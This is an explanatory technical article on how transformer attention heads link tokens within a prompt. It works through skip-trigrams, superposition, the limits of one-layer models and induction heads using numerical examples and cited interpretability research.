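# How Transformers Learn Associations Between Tokens in Context

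## What it means to associate tokens within a prompt

A transformer is the type of neural network behind most current language models. It takes a sequence of tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Given the prompt "Dax is a baker. Wug is a pilot. Dax works as a", a capable model will rate "baker" as a likely next word even if nothing in its training data links the name Dax to baking. The model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, stay the same while it processes the prompt, so it has to form the link between "Dax" and "baker" during that processing. Researchers call this in-context learning, which means using information in the prompt to improve predictions while the weights stay fixed.

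### Stored and in-context associations

A stored association is a link between tokens that the model learned in training and stores in its weights. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of "Barack", which is often followed by "Obama". An in-context association is a link that the model takes from the current prompt. For example, if the prompt contains "Dax is a baker", the model can link "Dax" to "baker". Without that sentence, the model has no more reason to pick "baker" than any other job. Changing the prompt does not remove the stored link from "Barack" to "Obama".

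The two are also stored in different places. *Complementary Roles of Activation and Parametric Memory in Few-Shot Learning* (2026) uses "parametric memory" for information stored in the weights and "activation memory" for information retained from the prompt. In a transformer, activation memory consists of vectors (the "keys" and "values" explained below) that the model computes for each token and keeps for use at later tokens.

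Most predictions probably draw on both the prompt and the weights. The prompt supplies Dax's job, while the weights supply the knowledge that "works as a" usually precedes an occupation and that "baker" is one. Elhage and colleagues found this mixture in very small models with a single attention layer. Most of the attention heads devoted much of their capacity to copying earlier tokens, but they copied a token only to places where stored statistics about neighbouring words made it plausible. Those models lacked the feed-forward layers that make up much of a real transformer, so the finding applies to large models only by analogy.

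The two kinds of association conflict when the prompt contradicts a fact that the model has memorised. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) measured the difference between the probability of the answer in the prompt and the probability of the memorised answer, across several models. Rephrasing the question or adding unrelated prose changed this difference substantially. Post-training (the training that follows the initial training on text) had inconsistent effects across model families. A correct answer about a real person could therefore come from either kind of association. Invented names like Dax are useful here because they avoid most of this problem.

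### From tokens to logits

The model first replaces each token with its embedding, a learned vector of $d$ numbers. Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, puts typical vocabularies at 30,000 to 130,000 tokens and typical values of $d$ at 768 to 8,192. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream, a running sum at each position to which every layer adds its output. The vector at one position after a given layer is the hidden state there. Leaving out the normalisation steps that rescale these vectors, layer $\ell$ does the following, in roughly the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*:

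$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{FF}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The feed-forward layer $\mathrm{FF}$ works on each position separately. It multiplies the hidden state by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Only the attention layer $\mathrm{Attn}$ moves information between positions, so the model can link "Dax" and "baker" only through attention.

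After the last layer, the model multiplies the hidden state at the final position by an "unembedding" matrix. This gives one number per vocabulary token, its logit $f(y)$. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities:

$$p(y) = \frac{e^{f(y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{f(y')}}$$

Adding 1 to a token's logit multiplies its odds against any other token by $e \approx 2.7$.

### One attention head, with numbers

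An attention layer contains several heads, which run in parallel and each add their own output to the residual stream. A head has four learned matrices. From the hidden state $h_t$ at the current position it computes a query $W_Q h_t$; from the hidden state $h_j$ at each position $j \le t$ it computes a key $W_K h_j$ and a value $W_V h_j$. These vectors have length $d_{\text{head}}$, often 64 or 128. The head then computes scores $s_{tj}$, attention weights $a_{tj}$ and an output $o_t$:

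$$s_{tj} = \frac{(W_Q h_t)\cdot(W_K h_j)}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}, \qquad a_{tj} = \frac{e^{s_{tj}}}{\sum_{i\le t} e^{s_{ti}}}, \qquad o_t = W_O \sum_{j\le t} a_{tj}\, W_V h_j$$

The restriction to $j \le t$ makes the attention causal: nothing flows from later tokens to earlier ones. (Models also need some way of encoding where each token stands, since the formula by itself ignores order among the earlier tokens. Several methods exist, and the example below does without one.)

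Suppose the input is just "Dax baker a", the current token is "a", and $d_{\text{head}} = 4$, so the head divides by $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Let the query at "a" be $(2, 2, 0, 0)$.

| Token | Key | Query · key | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dax | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.090 | (1, 0, 0, 0) |
| baker | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.665 | (0, 1, 0, 0) |
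| a | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.245 | (0, 0, 1, 0) |

The weighted mix of the values is $(0.090, 0.665, 0.245, 0)$, which is mostly the content of "baker". The matrix $W_O$ maps this to a vector of length $d$, which the head adds to the residual stream at "a". Suppose $W_O$ maps the second coordinate to a direction whose dot product with the unembedding vector of "baker" is 4, and the other coordinates have no effect on that token's logit. If later layers don't alter this effect, the logit of "baker" rises by $4 \times 0.665 = 2.66$, and its odds against any token with an unchanged logit rise by a factor of about 14.

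The four matrices act only in two pairs. The scores depend on $W_Q^\top W_K$, which Elhage and colleagues call the query-key circuit and which determines the positions the head attends to. The output depends on $W_O W_V$, the output-value circuit, which determines what the head copies from an attended position. In the example, the query-key circuit produces the 0.665 and the output-value circuit produces the 4. To show how separable the two circuits are, Elhage and colleagues propose running a model twice, recording all the attention weights the first time and holding them fixed the second time. In their attention-only models, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens, because all the nonlinearity is in computing the attention weights.

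The little head above would fail on the full prompt. "Pilot" is an occupation too, and if a key depends only on the word at its position, "pilot" may well get the same score as "baker", in which case the head promotes both jobs equally. To prefer "baker", the head needs a hidden state at "baker" that also carries some trace of "Dax", and an earlier layer has to write that trace. (Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it, depend on an earlier layer in a similar way.)

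### More vectors than dimensions

A hidden state therefore has to hold the word itself, traces of other words, and perhaps much more. One way to keep these items separate is to give each its own direction. If the directions are orthogonal, a dot product with one of them recovers the strength of that item with no contribution from the others. But a space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually orthogonal directions, far fewer than the number of tokens in a vocabulary.

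A space can hold many more unit vectors if they only need to be near-orthogonal, meaning that every pair has a dot product (an "overlap") between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ for some small $\varepsilon$. Two random unit vectors in $d$ dimensions typically overlap by about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the chance that their overlap falls outside this range is at most $2e^{-d\varepsilon^2/2}$. Since $N$ vectors form fewer than $N^2/2$ pairs, some set of $N$ near-orthogonal vectors must exist whenever $N \le e^{d\varepsilon^2/4}$. With $d = 4{,}096$, this guarantees about 28,000 vectors for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and about $6 \times 10^{17}$ for $\varepsilon = 0.2$. These guarantees come from choosing vectors at random, and Guha found that trained models pack vectors considerably better than the standard random-projection bound predicts.

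There is also a floor. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, cite a bound on how small the largest overlap among $N$ unit vectors can be:

$$\max_{i\neq j} |w_i\cdot w_j| \;\ge\; \sqrt{\frac{N-d}{d(N-1)}}$$

For 50,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions this comes to 0.031, very close to $1/\sqrt{1000}$.

The price of near-orthogonality is interference. Let a hidden state be $h = \sum_j z_j a_j$, where the $a_j$ are unit vectors and $z_j$ is the strength of item $j$. The dot product with $a_i$ is

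$$a_i \cdot h = z_i + \sum_{j\neq i} z_j\,(a_i\cdot a_j)$$

and the sum on the right is error. If at most $k$ items are present, with strengths no greater than 1, and every overlap is below $\varepsilon/k$, the error stays below $\varepsilon$. From this argument Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, derive that on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions suffice for a stock of $m$ items, and they prove a lower bound that nearly matches. So enlarging the stock costs little, while having more items present at the same moment costs a lot. They also show that the $a_j$ can overlap heavily with one another if the model reads each item with a separate probe vector; it is then the probe that must be nearly orthogonal to the other items' vectors.

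Superposition means storing more features than there are dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them. When the features were active most of the time, a network kept the two most important ones and dropped the rest. When each feature was rarely active, the network stored additional features at overlapping angles, and a ReLU at the output filtered out small amounts of interference. A purely linear network did not store additional features, no matter how rarely each one was active.

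The evidence from real language models is decent but uneven. Liu and colleagues examined the output matrices of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, and found that the mean squared overlap between token vectors falls roughly as $1/d$, as near-orthogonality would predict. Guha surveyed input embeddings and found many models whose similarities cluster tightly around zero. But in a second class of models, mostly with smaller $d$, the average similarity between two tokens typically lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so their embeddings are not near-orthogonal in any useful sense. *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (2026) raises the possibility that overlap between related features encodes their relation, in which case it would be a mistake to treat all overlap as noise. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language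 models as a hypothesis. Liu and colleagues and Guha also measured overlap only between single tokens, which is weak evidence about whether a model has separate directions for combinations of tokens.

### Subsequences and how many there are

The relevant combinations are subsequences. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, define a subsequence as anything that remains after deleting zero or more elements of a sequence and keeping the rest in order. The remaining tokens need not have been adjacent. "Dax baker Dax works as a" is a subsequence of the opening prompt and contains what the model needs for the right answer, but "Dax pilot Dax works as a" is also a subsequence of that prompt, and it suggests the wrong answer.

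A prompt of 20 tokens has $2^{19} = 524{,}288$ subsequences that end at the last token (slightly fewer distinct ones if tokens repeat), because each of the 19 earlier tokens can be either included or left out. Each additional token in the prompt doubles the number.

Suppose a hidden state with $d = 4{,}096$ contained a vector for every one of these subsequences, all at strength 1 and in random, nearly orthogonal directions. The overlaps are around $1/\sqrt{d}$ and vary in sign, so the interference on any one reading is typically about $\sqrt{524{,}288/4{,}096} = \sqrt{128} \approx 11$, against a signal of 1, and none of the vectors could be read. The hidden state might still encode the 20 tokens and their order, which determine every subsequence, but it cannot have a separate readable entry for each subsequence. Any scheme that represents subsequences as directions has to leave out nearly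 all of them or give them weights close to zero, and which ones it keeps will determine whether the model outputs "baker" or "pilot" for Dax.

Sun and colleagues claim that transformers can work this way, with each hidden state a weighted sum of vectors for selected subsequences that end at its position. Can a transformer's weights be set so that its hidden states have this form? Do the hidden states of transformers trained on ordinary text have it, and does it account for the tokens they predict?

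## How one attention layer links pairs of tokens

The smallest transformer that can link tokens has one attention layer and no feed-forward layers. Elhage and colleagues showed that the logits of such a model split exactly into a sum of simple terms. We can use these terms to work out what a single layer can do with the prompt about Dax and Wug, and where it fails.

### Expanding the logits into paths

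Let $x_j$ be the token at position $j$, written as a vector with a 1 in that token's place in the vocabulary and zeros everywhere else. The embedding matrix $W_E$ turns it into the starting hidden state $W_E x_j$. Each head $k$ adds its output at the current position $t$, and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the total into logits (leaving out normalisation and position, as before):

$$f = W_U\Big(W_E x_t + \sum_k \sum_{j\le t} a^k_{tj}\, W_O^k W_V^k W_E x_j\Big)$$

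Multiplying out the bracket gives

$$f = (W_U W_E)\, x_t \;+\; \sum_k \sum_{j\le t} a^k_{tj}\,(W_U W_O^k W_V^k W_E)\, x_j$$

This step is called path expansion, because each term now follows one route from an input token to the logits.

The term $(W_U W_E)\,x_t$, called the direct path, depends only on the current token, so it can represent only bigram statistics, meaning how often each token follows the current one. A model with no attention layers would consist of this term alone. In a model with attention heads, the direct path represents any bigram statistics that the other terms don't.

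The head terms add the effect of earlier tokens. The product $W_U W_O^k W_V^k W_E$ is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Its entry for tokens A and C is how much the head raises the logit of C when it attends only to A. The attention weights come from a second table of the same size, $W_E^\top (W_Q^k)^\top W_K^k W_E$. It holds the score, before scaling, that token A gets when B is the current token. Together the two tables give rules of the form "if A came earlier and the current token is B, raise C". Elhage and colleagues call such a rule a skip-trigram and write it "A … B C". With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

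### A skip-trigram with numbers

One of their examples is "keep … in mind". Suppose the prompt is "keep that in", and a head at "in" gives "keep" a score of 3 and the other two tokens a score of 0. Since $e^3 \approx 20.1$, the attention weight on "keep" is $20.1/22.1 = 0.91$. If full attention to "keep" raises the logit of "mind" by 4, and the other tokens don't affect it, the head adds $0.91 \times 4 = 3.64$ to that logit.

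Suppose the direct path from "in" contributes 1 to "mind" and 4 to "the". The totals are 4.64 and 4, so "mind" is about 1.9 times as likely as "the". In "leave that in", where the head adds nothing, "mind" is only $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ times as likely as "the".

Now suppose the same head also has to support "keep … at bay". Its contribution to a logit is an attention weight that depends on A and B, multiplied by a table entry that depends on A and C. Neither factor depends on both B and C. To support both phrases, the head needs strong attention to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and large entries from "keep" to both "mind" and "bay". But then it also promotes "keep in bay" and "keep at mind", by as much as the correct phrases if the attention weights and table entries are the same. Elhage and colleagues frequently saw such errors in trained one-layer models. They call them bugs, though they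 think the tradeoff is probably good for the model overall. The direct path can partly offset these errors, for instance by giving "bay" a very low logit after "in", but that lowers "bay" after every "in", with or without "keep".

The product form also matters for the idea that hidden states contain vectors for subsequences, because a single head does not give each pair of tokens its own direction. For example, the vectors it writes for "keep … in" and "keep … at" differ only in length.

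Two heads in the same layer can avoid the crossing errors that limit a single head. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023) describes how, using a toy model trained on invented skip-trigrams that all start with the same token. Applied to this example, one head always attends to the current token and promotes its completion, "mind" after "in" and "bay" after "at". The other head attends to "keep" if it is present and adds nothing. If "keep" is absent, it attends to the current token and subtracts exactly what the first head added. The completion is therefore promoted only when "keep" is in the prompt. Two heads were enough to handle a large number of such skip-trigrams with zero loss, although the heads in trained models divided the skip-trigrams between them instead of taking on these two roles.

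This trick works because tokens compete for attention. The same competition means that a list of skip-trigrams, each with a fixed strength, is not a complete description of a one-layer model. Add a fourth token with a score of 6 to "keep that in". Since $e^6 \approx 403$, the weight on "keep" drops from 0.91 to 0.05 and the boost to "mind" from 3.64 to 0.19. One extra token has switched the skip-trigram off. (Elhage and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that an attention weight depends on all the tokens available to the head.)

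Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, also argues that one layer can do more than apply skip-trigrams. The task is a symbolic version of completing "When John and Mary …, John gave … to" with "Mary". A model with one head gave each name a probability of about 50%. A model with two heads was always right. One head raised the scores of both names, and the other mostly raised the correct name's score relative to the wrong one's.

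This seems weaker evidence than the competition between tokens, because the template was fixed. A rule that uses position can add 1 to the logit of each name in the opening clause and subtract 1 from the logit of the name after that clause, which leaves only the right name with a positive score. When Adhikari trained the model without position information, accuracy fell to about 70%. The model also saw all 60 possible sequences in every training batch, so its perfect accuracy doesn't show whether it can handle new names.

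### Why one layer cannot pick up a new pairing

In "Dax is a baker. Wug is a pilot. Dax works as a", two table entries can raise the logit of "baker". The entry from "Dax" to "baker" would be a stored association, and we would not expect training to have created one for an invented name. The entry from "baker" to "baker" is a copying entry, which raises a word's logit because the word has already appeared. This makes "baker" more likely than jobs that aren't in the prompt, but "pilot" also has a copying entry, so its logit can rise in the same way.

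Copying entries are common. If a head's table has positive eigenvalues, some combinations of tokens raise their own logits, and by this measure 10 of the 12 heads in one of Elhage and colleagues' models were copying heads. The measure is imperfect, because a table with only positive eigenvalues can still lower the logit of some individual token. Elhage and colleagues describe copying as a very primitive form of in-context learning. Some heads can also copy a word that is split into different tokens when it reappears. A tokenizer may store " Ralph" with its leading space as one token but split "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". When " Ralph" is in the prompt, some heads respond to a later "R" by attending back to " Ralph" and promoting "alph", using a rule stored in their weights.

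Swapping the jobs in the original prompt gives "Dax is a pilot. Wug is a baker. Dax works as a", which contains the same tokens the same number of times and ends in the same token. Without position information, every score, attention weight and logit is identical for the two prompts, so the model must give the same answer to both. With position information, these values can differ, but the key at "baker" and the query at the final "a" still lack the necessary information about "Dax".

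*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves a formal version of this limit for the induction task, the pattern-copying that induction heads perform. A one-layer transformer can do this task only if it is exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer needs to be. The proof is based on counting how much information can get from one part of the prompt to the answer.

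A similar rough count applies to the Dax prompt. Suppose the prompt lists $N$ names in a fixed order, each a baker or a pilot, and then asks about one. The last token is always "a" in the same position, so each head's query there is always the same. From a given list, the head therefore receives the same $d_{\text{head}} + 1$ numbers whichever name the question contains. The weighted sum of values supplies $d_{\text{head}}$ of them, and the sum of the exponentiated scores is the other. Because these numbers must work for a question about any name, they have to encode all $N$ jobs, which takes $N$ bits.

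A layer with 32 heads, $d_{\text{head}} = 128$ and 16 bits per number has room for $32 \times 129 \times 16 \approx 66{,}000$ bits, so the bound rules out doing the task in one such layer for very long lists, but not for two names. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) states the result as a single layer being unable to compute the induction task if its size grows more slowly than the sequence length. For short prompts, the evidence comes from 2023 experiments, cited in the 2024 proof, in which researchers found it difficult to train one-layer transformers on the task but could train two-layer ones.

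### Which table entries matter

Elhage and colleagues found their skip-trigrams by searching the tables for large entries, but a large entry may only reflect interference between overlapping vectors and do nothing useful.

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026), Turner, Wu and Batson measured how often this happens. Their model had one layer with four attention heads, a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, a residual stream of 256 dimensions and 2.9 million parameters. Unlike the models above, it also had a feed-forward layer. They approximated the feed-forward layer with 4,096 features, units easier to interpret than its neurons, and kept the approximation error as a separate term. Multiplying out every path between tokens, positions, features and logits gave 331 million "virtual weights", each linking one of these items directly to another.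 An interference weight is a virtual weight that is irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

They scored each weight's effectiveness, which estimates how much the output probabilities change when the weight is removed. For a weight $w$ that feeds the logit of token $j$, the formula is

$$\text{effectiveness}(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\; \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1-p_j)\big]$$

where $s$ is the activity of the weight's source, $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and the average runs over about 537 million tokens of text. With $w = 2$ and $s = 1$, the score is 0.5 when $p_j = 0.5$ and only 0.0002 when $p_j = 0.0001$. A large weight towards a token that the rest of the model rules out therefore scores close to zero.

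A weight's helpfulness is the average change in the loss (the negative log of the probability the model assigns to the correct token) when that weight is removed. A weight is helpful if the loss rises without it and harmful if the loss falls. Measuring this takes a lot of compute for weights that don't feed a logit directly, so Turner and colleagues estimated it for a random sample of 7,765 weights.

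Interference occurs, for example, when the model completes "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". On the direct path, the largest weight from "IN" goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this weight makes the prediction worse whenever it affects the output. Other paths suppress "utions", and this weight's effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the best weights from "IN". But for a feature that responds to Chinese text, the largest weights, which go to Chinese punctuation and the bytes that begin Chinese characters, are helpful.

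The number of interference weights among the 331 million depends on where one draws the line, because there is no clean gap between useful and useless weights. In the sample, 47.6% had positive average helpfulness, about 13% had no effect, and roughly 40% had a harmful average. Many of these averages are too close to zero to be sure of the sign. In total, the helpful effects in the sample were about 13 times as large as the harmful ones.

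Removing weights, starting with the least effective, gave these results on held-out text, where the full model's loss is about 3.38 nats (units of natural logarithm):

| Share of virtual weights removed | Increase in loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.01 |
| 85% | 0.07 |

Removing the smallest weights first did far more damage. But even the 15% of weights that remain in the last row number about 50 million, many more than the original model has parameters. When Turner and colleagues kept only 1%, roughly the size of the original model, performance suffered badly. They suspect that tokens and features are the wrong units, and that the same model might look much sparser in different ones.

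### Reading heads in larger models

In a deep model, the inputs to most heads already contain the output of earlier layers, so nobody can read their attention patterns from a token-by-token table. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) tried describing the patterns with short programs. They recorded each head's attention weights on simple children's stories and gave a summary of the weights to a language model, which wrote a Python function to predict them from the text alone. They did this for all 1,664 heads of BERT, GPT-2, TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3B, and matched each head with the best-fitting program from the whole collection. For nearly all heads in GPT-2 and TinyLlama, the best fit was written for a different head.

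Hayes and colleagues tested the programs by running the models with the programs' attention weights in place of the heads' own. They left the output-value circuit unchanged, so a program explains only where a head attends, not what it copies. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose by 16% on average in the best case, equivalent to about 0.15 nats of loss. Accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks did not drop significantly until more than 30–40% of heads were replaced. They conclude that the programs almost completely capture what those heads do.

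That conclusion looks too strong. They replaced the best-fitting heads first, and many of these attend mostly to the first token and contribute little. In TinyLlama, deleting up to about a quarter of all heads raised perplexity no more than replacing them did. On the benchmarks, deletion and replacement gave nearly the same results until about half of the heads in GPT-2 and a third in TinyLlama were gone. The programs do better than deletion beyond those points, and in GPT-2 and Llama-3B they do better on perplexity at every level tested, so they do capture some of what important heads do. But the programs probably explain well below 30–40% of heads.

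A single head may also be the wrong unit to explain. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained a replacement for one attention layer of an 18-layer model. The replacement had 100,000 features, each of which could use a mixture of the layer's heads. When they restricted every feature to one head, the replacement usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. They also found a continuous range of features, from narrow ones that act like skip-trigrams to broad ones that copy a lot of information, though they had expected a gap between the two kinds. These results are preliminary, and Jermyn and colleagues compare them to remarks at a lab meeting, but they suggest that in larger models several heads often work together to link two tokens.

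## How two layers complete a pattern seen earlier in the prompt

In a one-layer model, the key at "baker" has no information about "Dax". In a two-layer model, a first-layer head can copy information about "Dax" to the "baker" position, where second-layer heads can use it in their keys. The best-studied circuit of this kind completes "A B … A" with "B", and its second-layer head is called the induction head.

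In the prompt about Dax and Wug, other words stand between each name and its job, which makes the task harder. A simpler prompt to start with is "Dax baker Wug pilot Dax", where "baker" directly follows the first "Dax" and is still the right continuation.

### From a trace to a match

The first-layer head is a previous-token head, which attends to the position just before the current one. If all its attention goes there, the hidden state at position $j$ after the first layer is (with superscripts for layers)

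$$h_j = W_E x_j + W_O^1 W_V^1 W_E x_{j-1}$$

The first term is the token itself and the second is the trace of the token before it. The induction head at the current position $t$ gives position $j$ a score of $h_t^\top (W_Q^2)^\top W_K^2 h_j$, before scaling. Each hidden state has two terms, so this product has four. The one that matters for induction pairs the current token with the trace at $j$:

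$$x_t^\top \big[\, W_E^\top (W_Q^2)^\top W_K^2 \; W_O^1 W_V^1 W_E \,\big]\, x_{j-1}$$

The bracket is a token-by-token table like those of a one-layer model. If its diagonal entries are large and the rest are close to zero, position $j$ gets a high score whenever the token before it matches the current token, whichever token that is. This is called key composition because a later head computes its keys from an earlier head's output. The token at $j$ does not affect this term, and only the output-value circuit uses it, by copying it.

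Suppose the previous-token head puts 0.9 of its attention on the previous token and 0.1 on the current one. Suppose also that every diagonal entry is 5 after scaling and that everything else in the score is zero. At the final "Dax", the score of each position is then 5 times the strength of the trace of "Dax" there. (The prompt begins with a start token, as in many models.)

| Token | Trace from the first layer | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight |
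|---|---|---|---|---|
| start token | 1.0 start | 0 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Dax | 0.9 start, 0.1 Dax | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.017 |
| baker | 0.9 Dax, 0.1 baker | 4.5 | 90.02 | 0.935 |
| Wug | 0.9 baker, 0.1 Wug | 0 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| pilot | 0.9 Wug, 0.1 pilot | 0 | 1.00 | 0.010 |
| Dax (current) | 0.9 pilot, 0.1 Dax | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.017 |

If the output-value circuit has copying entries of 4, the logit of "baker" rises by $4 \times 0.935 = 3.74$ and that of "pilot" by 0.04, which multiplies the odds of "baker" against "pilot" by about 40. In "Dax pilot Wug baker Dax", the strong trace of "Dax" is at "pilot", and the same weights raise the logit of "pilot" by 3.74, so the model needs no stored association between "Dax" and either job.

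Trained models find this solution. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer to recall the label of an item from a list of item-label pairs. They rewrote its weight matrices as tables over tokens and positions. In the first layer, one line of large entries made each position attend to the one before it. In the second layer, a diagonal matched the current token with the token the first head had retrieved. A diagonal in the output matrix turned the token retrieved by the second head into the prediction.

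Muşat and colleagues also built a simplified version of the model in which, under their assumptions, training can change only 19 numbers. When they let just three of these numbers change, one for each step of the circuit, the loss fell much as it did with all 19, and slightly sooner. So the three steps are enough in this setting, though it is far simpler than language.

### Why a standard transformer needs the second layer

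If one-layer models fail at induction only because their keys lack the preceding token, putting that token into the key should be enough to fix them. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, tested this explanation by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head mixes the key at a position with the key at the previous one:

$$k'_j = \sigma(\alpha)\,k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\,k_{j-1}$$

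Here $\sigma(\alpha)$ is a number between 0 and 1 that the head learns. These keys give a single layer the information that the previous-token head would otherwise supply. One-layer models with this change became much better at using context, which ordinary one-layer models never did, and two-layer models with the change improved earlier in training. This is good evidence that ordinary one-layer models don't make this improvement because their keys lack the preceding token, since one extra number per head adds almost nothing else.

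The second layer also makes the rule independent of the particular tokens. Song, Xu and Zhong (2024), in *Out-of-distribution generalization via composition*, trained models on sequences of 64 random tokens in which a segment of 10 to 19 tokens occurred twice. They then tested the models on repeated segments of 25 tokens drawn from a different distribution. A two-layer model learned to copy these too, while a one-layer model learned only which tokens were common in training. Just as the two-layer model began to copy correctly on the new sequences, the diagonal entries in the product of its second layer's query-key matrix and its first layer's output-value matrix rose sharply above the other entries.

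Two layers can also do induction through query composition instead of key composition. Olsson and colleagues saw signs of this in GPT-2, which adds a vector for each position to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the second "Dax" to the first and copies its position vector. A later head shifts that vector forward by one position in its query, so it attends to "baker". Models that keep position information out of the residual stream can't use this method.

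### What happens when the heads are gone

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. An induction head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence ("prefix matching") and raises that token's logit ("copying"). Because the sequence is random, the head can't rely on associations learned in training.

To test whether models depend on induction heads, Olsson and colleagues removed heads one at a time and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In intact models with more than one layer, the difference was about 0.4 nats, regardless of model size. In small attention-only models, almost all of it seemed to come from induction heads. In small models with feed-forward layers, the researchers were confident that induction heads helped, but they had only suggestive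 evidence that these heads were the main cause. They did not remove heads from their large models, which had up to 13 billion parameters, and relied on correlations instead. For example, induction heads appeared during training in the same short window in which the models got better at using context.

The difference in loss is an imperfect measure of in-context learning. Removing most of the other heads increased it, apparently because a model that gets worse at ordinary prediction makes more errors that copying can correct. A fall in late-token loss is also not the same as learning a task from a few examples. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with "function vector" heads, whose outputs carry information about which task the prompt demonstrates. They argue that the function vector heads are the main contributors to few-shot performance. Induction therefore shouldn't be equated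 with in-context learning in general.

Experiments on larger models now provide causal evidence for copying itself. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) distinguished heads that copy the next token from heads that copy a whole word or name. For example, a tokenizer may split "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". Their prompt contained random tokens followed by the whole word, then the same random tokens followed by "w" alone. They replaced the first half with unrelated tokens, leaving nothing to copy, and restored one head's output from the intact prompt at the position just before the final "w". If this made "ax" more likely after "w", the head's output carried information beyond the next token, "w". They called the average increase the head's concept copying score. The token copying score is the corresponding increase for the next token in a sequence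 of random tokens.

The two scores picked out largely different heads in Llama-2-7b, Llama-3-8b, OLMo-2-7b and Pythia-6.9b. When Llama-2-7b was about to copy "windowpane", which it splits into "window", "p" and "ane", the token heads attended to "window" and the concept heads to "ane". Earlier research found that models tend to gather information about a multi-token word at its last token. Some heads also raised the probability of later tokens in a random sequence, but the largest such effect was at most a third as large as for real names, which suggests that concept heads copy meaningful units and not just longer strings.

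Feucht and colleagues then replaced the outputs of the top heads of each kind with their averages over random documents. The models had to complete lists of ten words, either by repeating them or by giving translations, synonyms or antonyms. In Llama-2-7b the results were:

| Task | Concept heads removed | Token heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Copy nonsense tokens | little effect | fails |
| Copy English words | little effect | little effect |
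| Translate, or give synonyms or antonyms | accuracy falls | little effect |

This is strong evidence because each kind of removal damages a task that the other leaves intact. Feucht and colleagues also avoided circularity by choosing the concept heads based on how they copied names and then testing them on translation. With 32 token heads removed, Llama-2-7b paraphrased a sentence it would otherwise have copied exactly, changing "my comments to his lines" to "my comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b rewrote a Python loop as a one-line list comprehension.

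The separation isn't perfect. Removing token heads from Pythia gave less clear results, and the difference between translation and exact copying was smaller when every word was a single token. One head in Llama-2-7b had the third-highest token copying score but also attended to the ends of words. Feucht and colleagues suggest that some heads may copy the next "thing", whether that is a token or a concept.

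### Matching features instead of tokens

The matrices in the worked example compare "Dax" with a trace of "Dax", but nothing restricts the comparison to identical tokens. Suppose each hidden state is a sum of features, directions that stand for recognisable properties. If $h_t = \sum_p u_p f_p$ and $h_j = \sum_q v_q f_q$, the score before scaling is

$$\sum_{p,q} u_p\, v_q\, (W_Q f_p)\cdot(W_K f_q)$$

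In literal induction, the largest term pairs "the current token is X" with "the previous token was X". A head can also have a large term for two features that are related but not the same. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for explaining attention patterns in terms of such pairs.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, used this kind of analysis on Claude Haiku 3.5, a model made by Anthropic. One head matches rhymes. When a line of verse ends in "gleam", the head attends from that word to the line break after an earlier "dream". The main feature on the query side represents the "ea" sound at the end of a line, and the main one on the key side represents a line break after an "ee" sound. The output-value circuit then copies the line break as a literal induction head would, so only the query-key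 circuit's matching is fuzzy. Other heads matched words across languages, antonyms, kinship terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or items in the same position in two lists. Induction heads in early layers tended to copy literally, and the fuzzier ones were more common in the middle layers.

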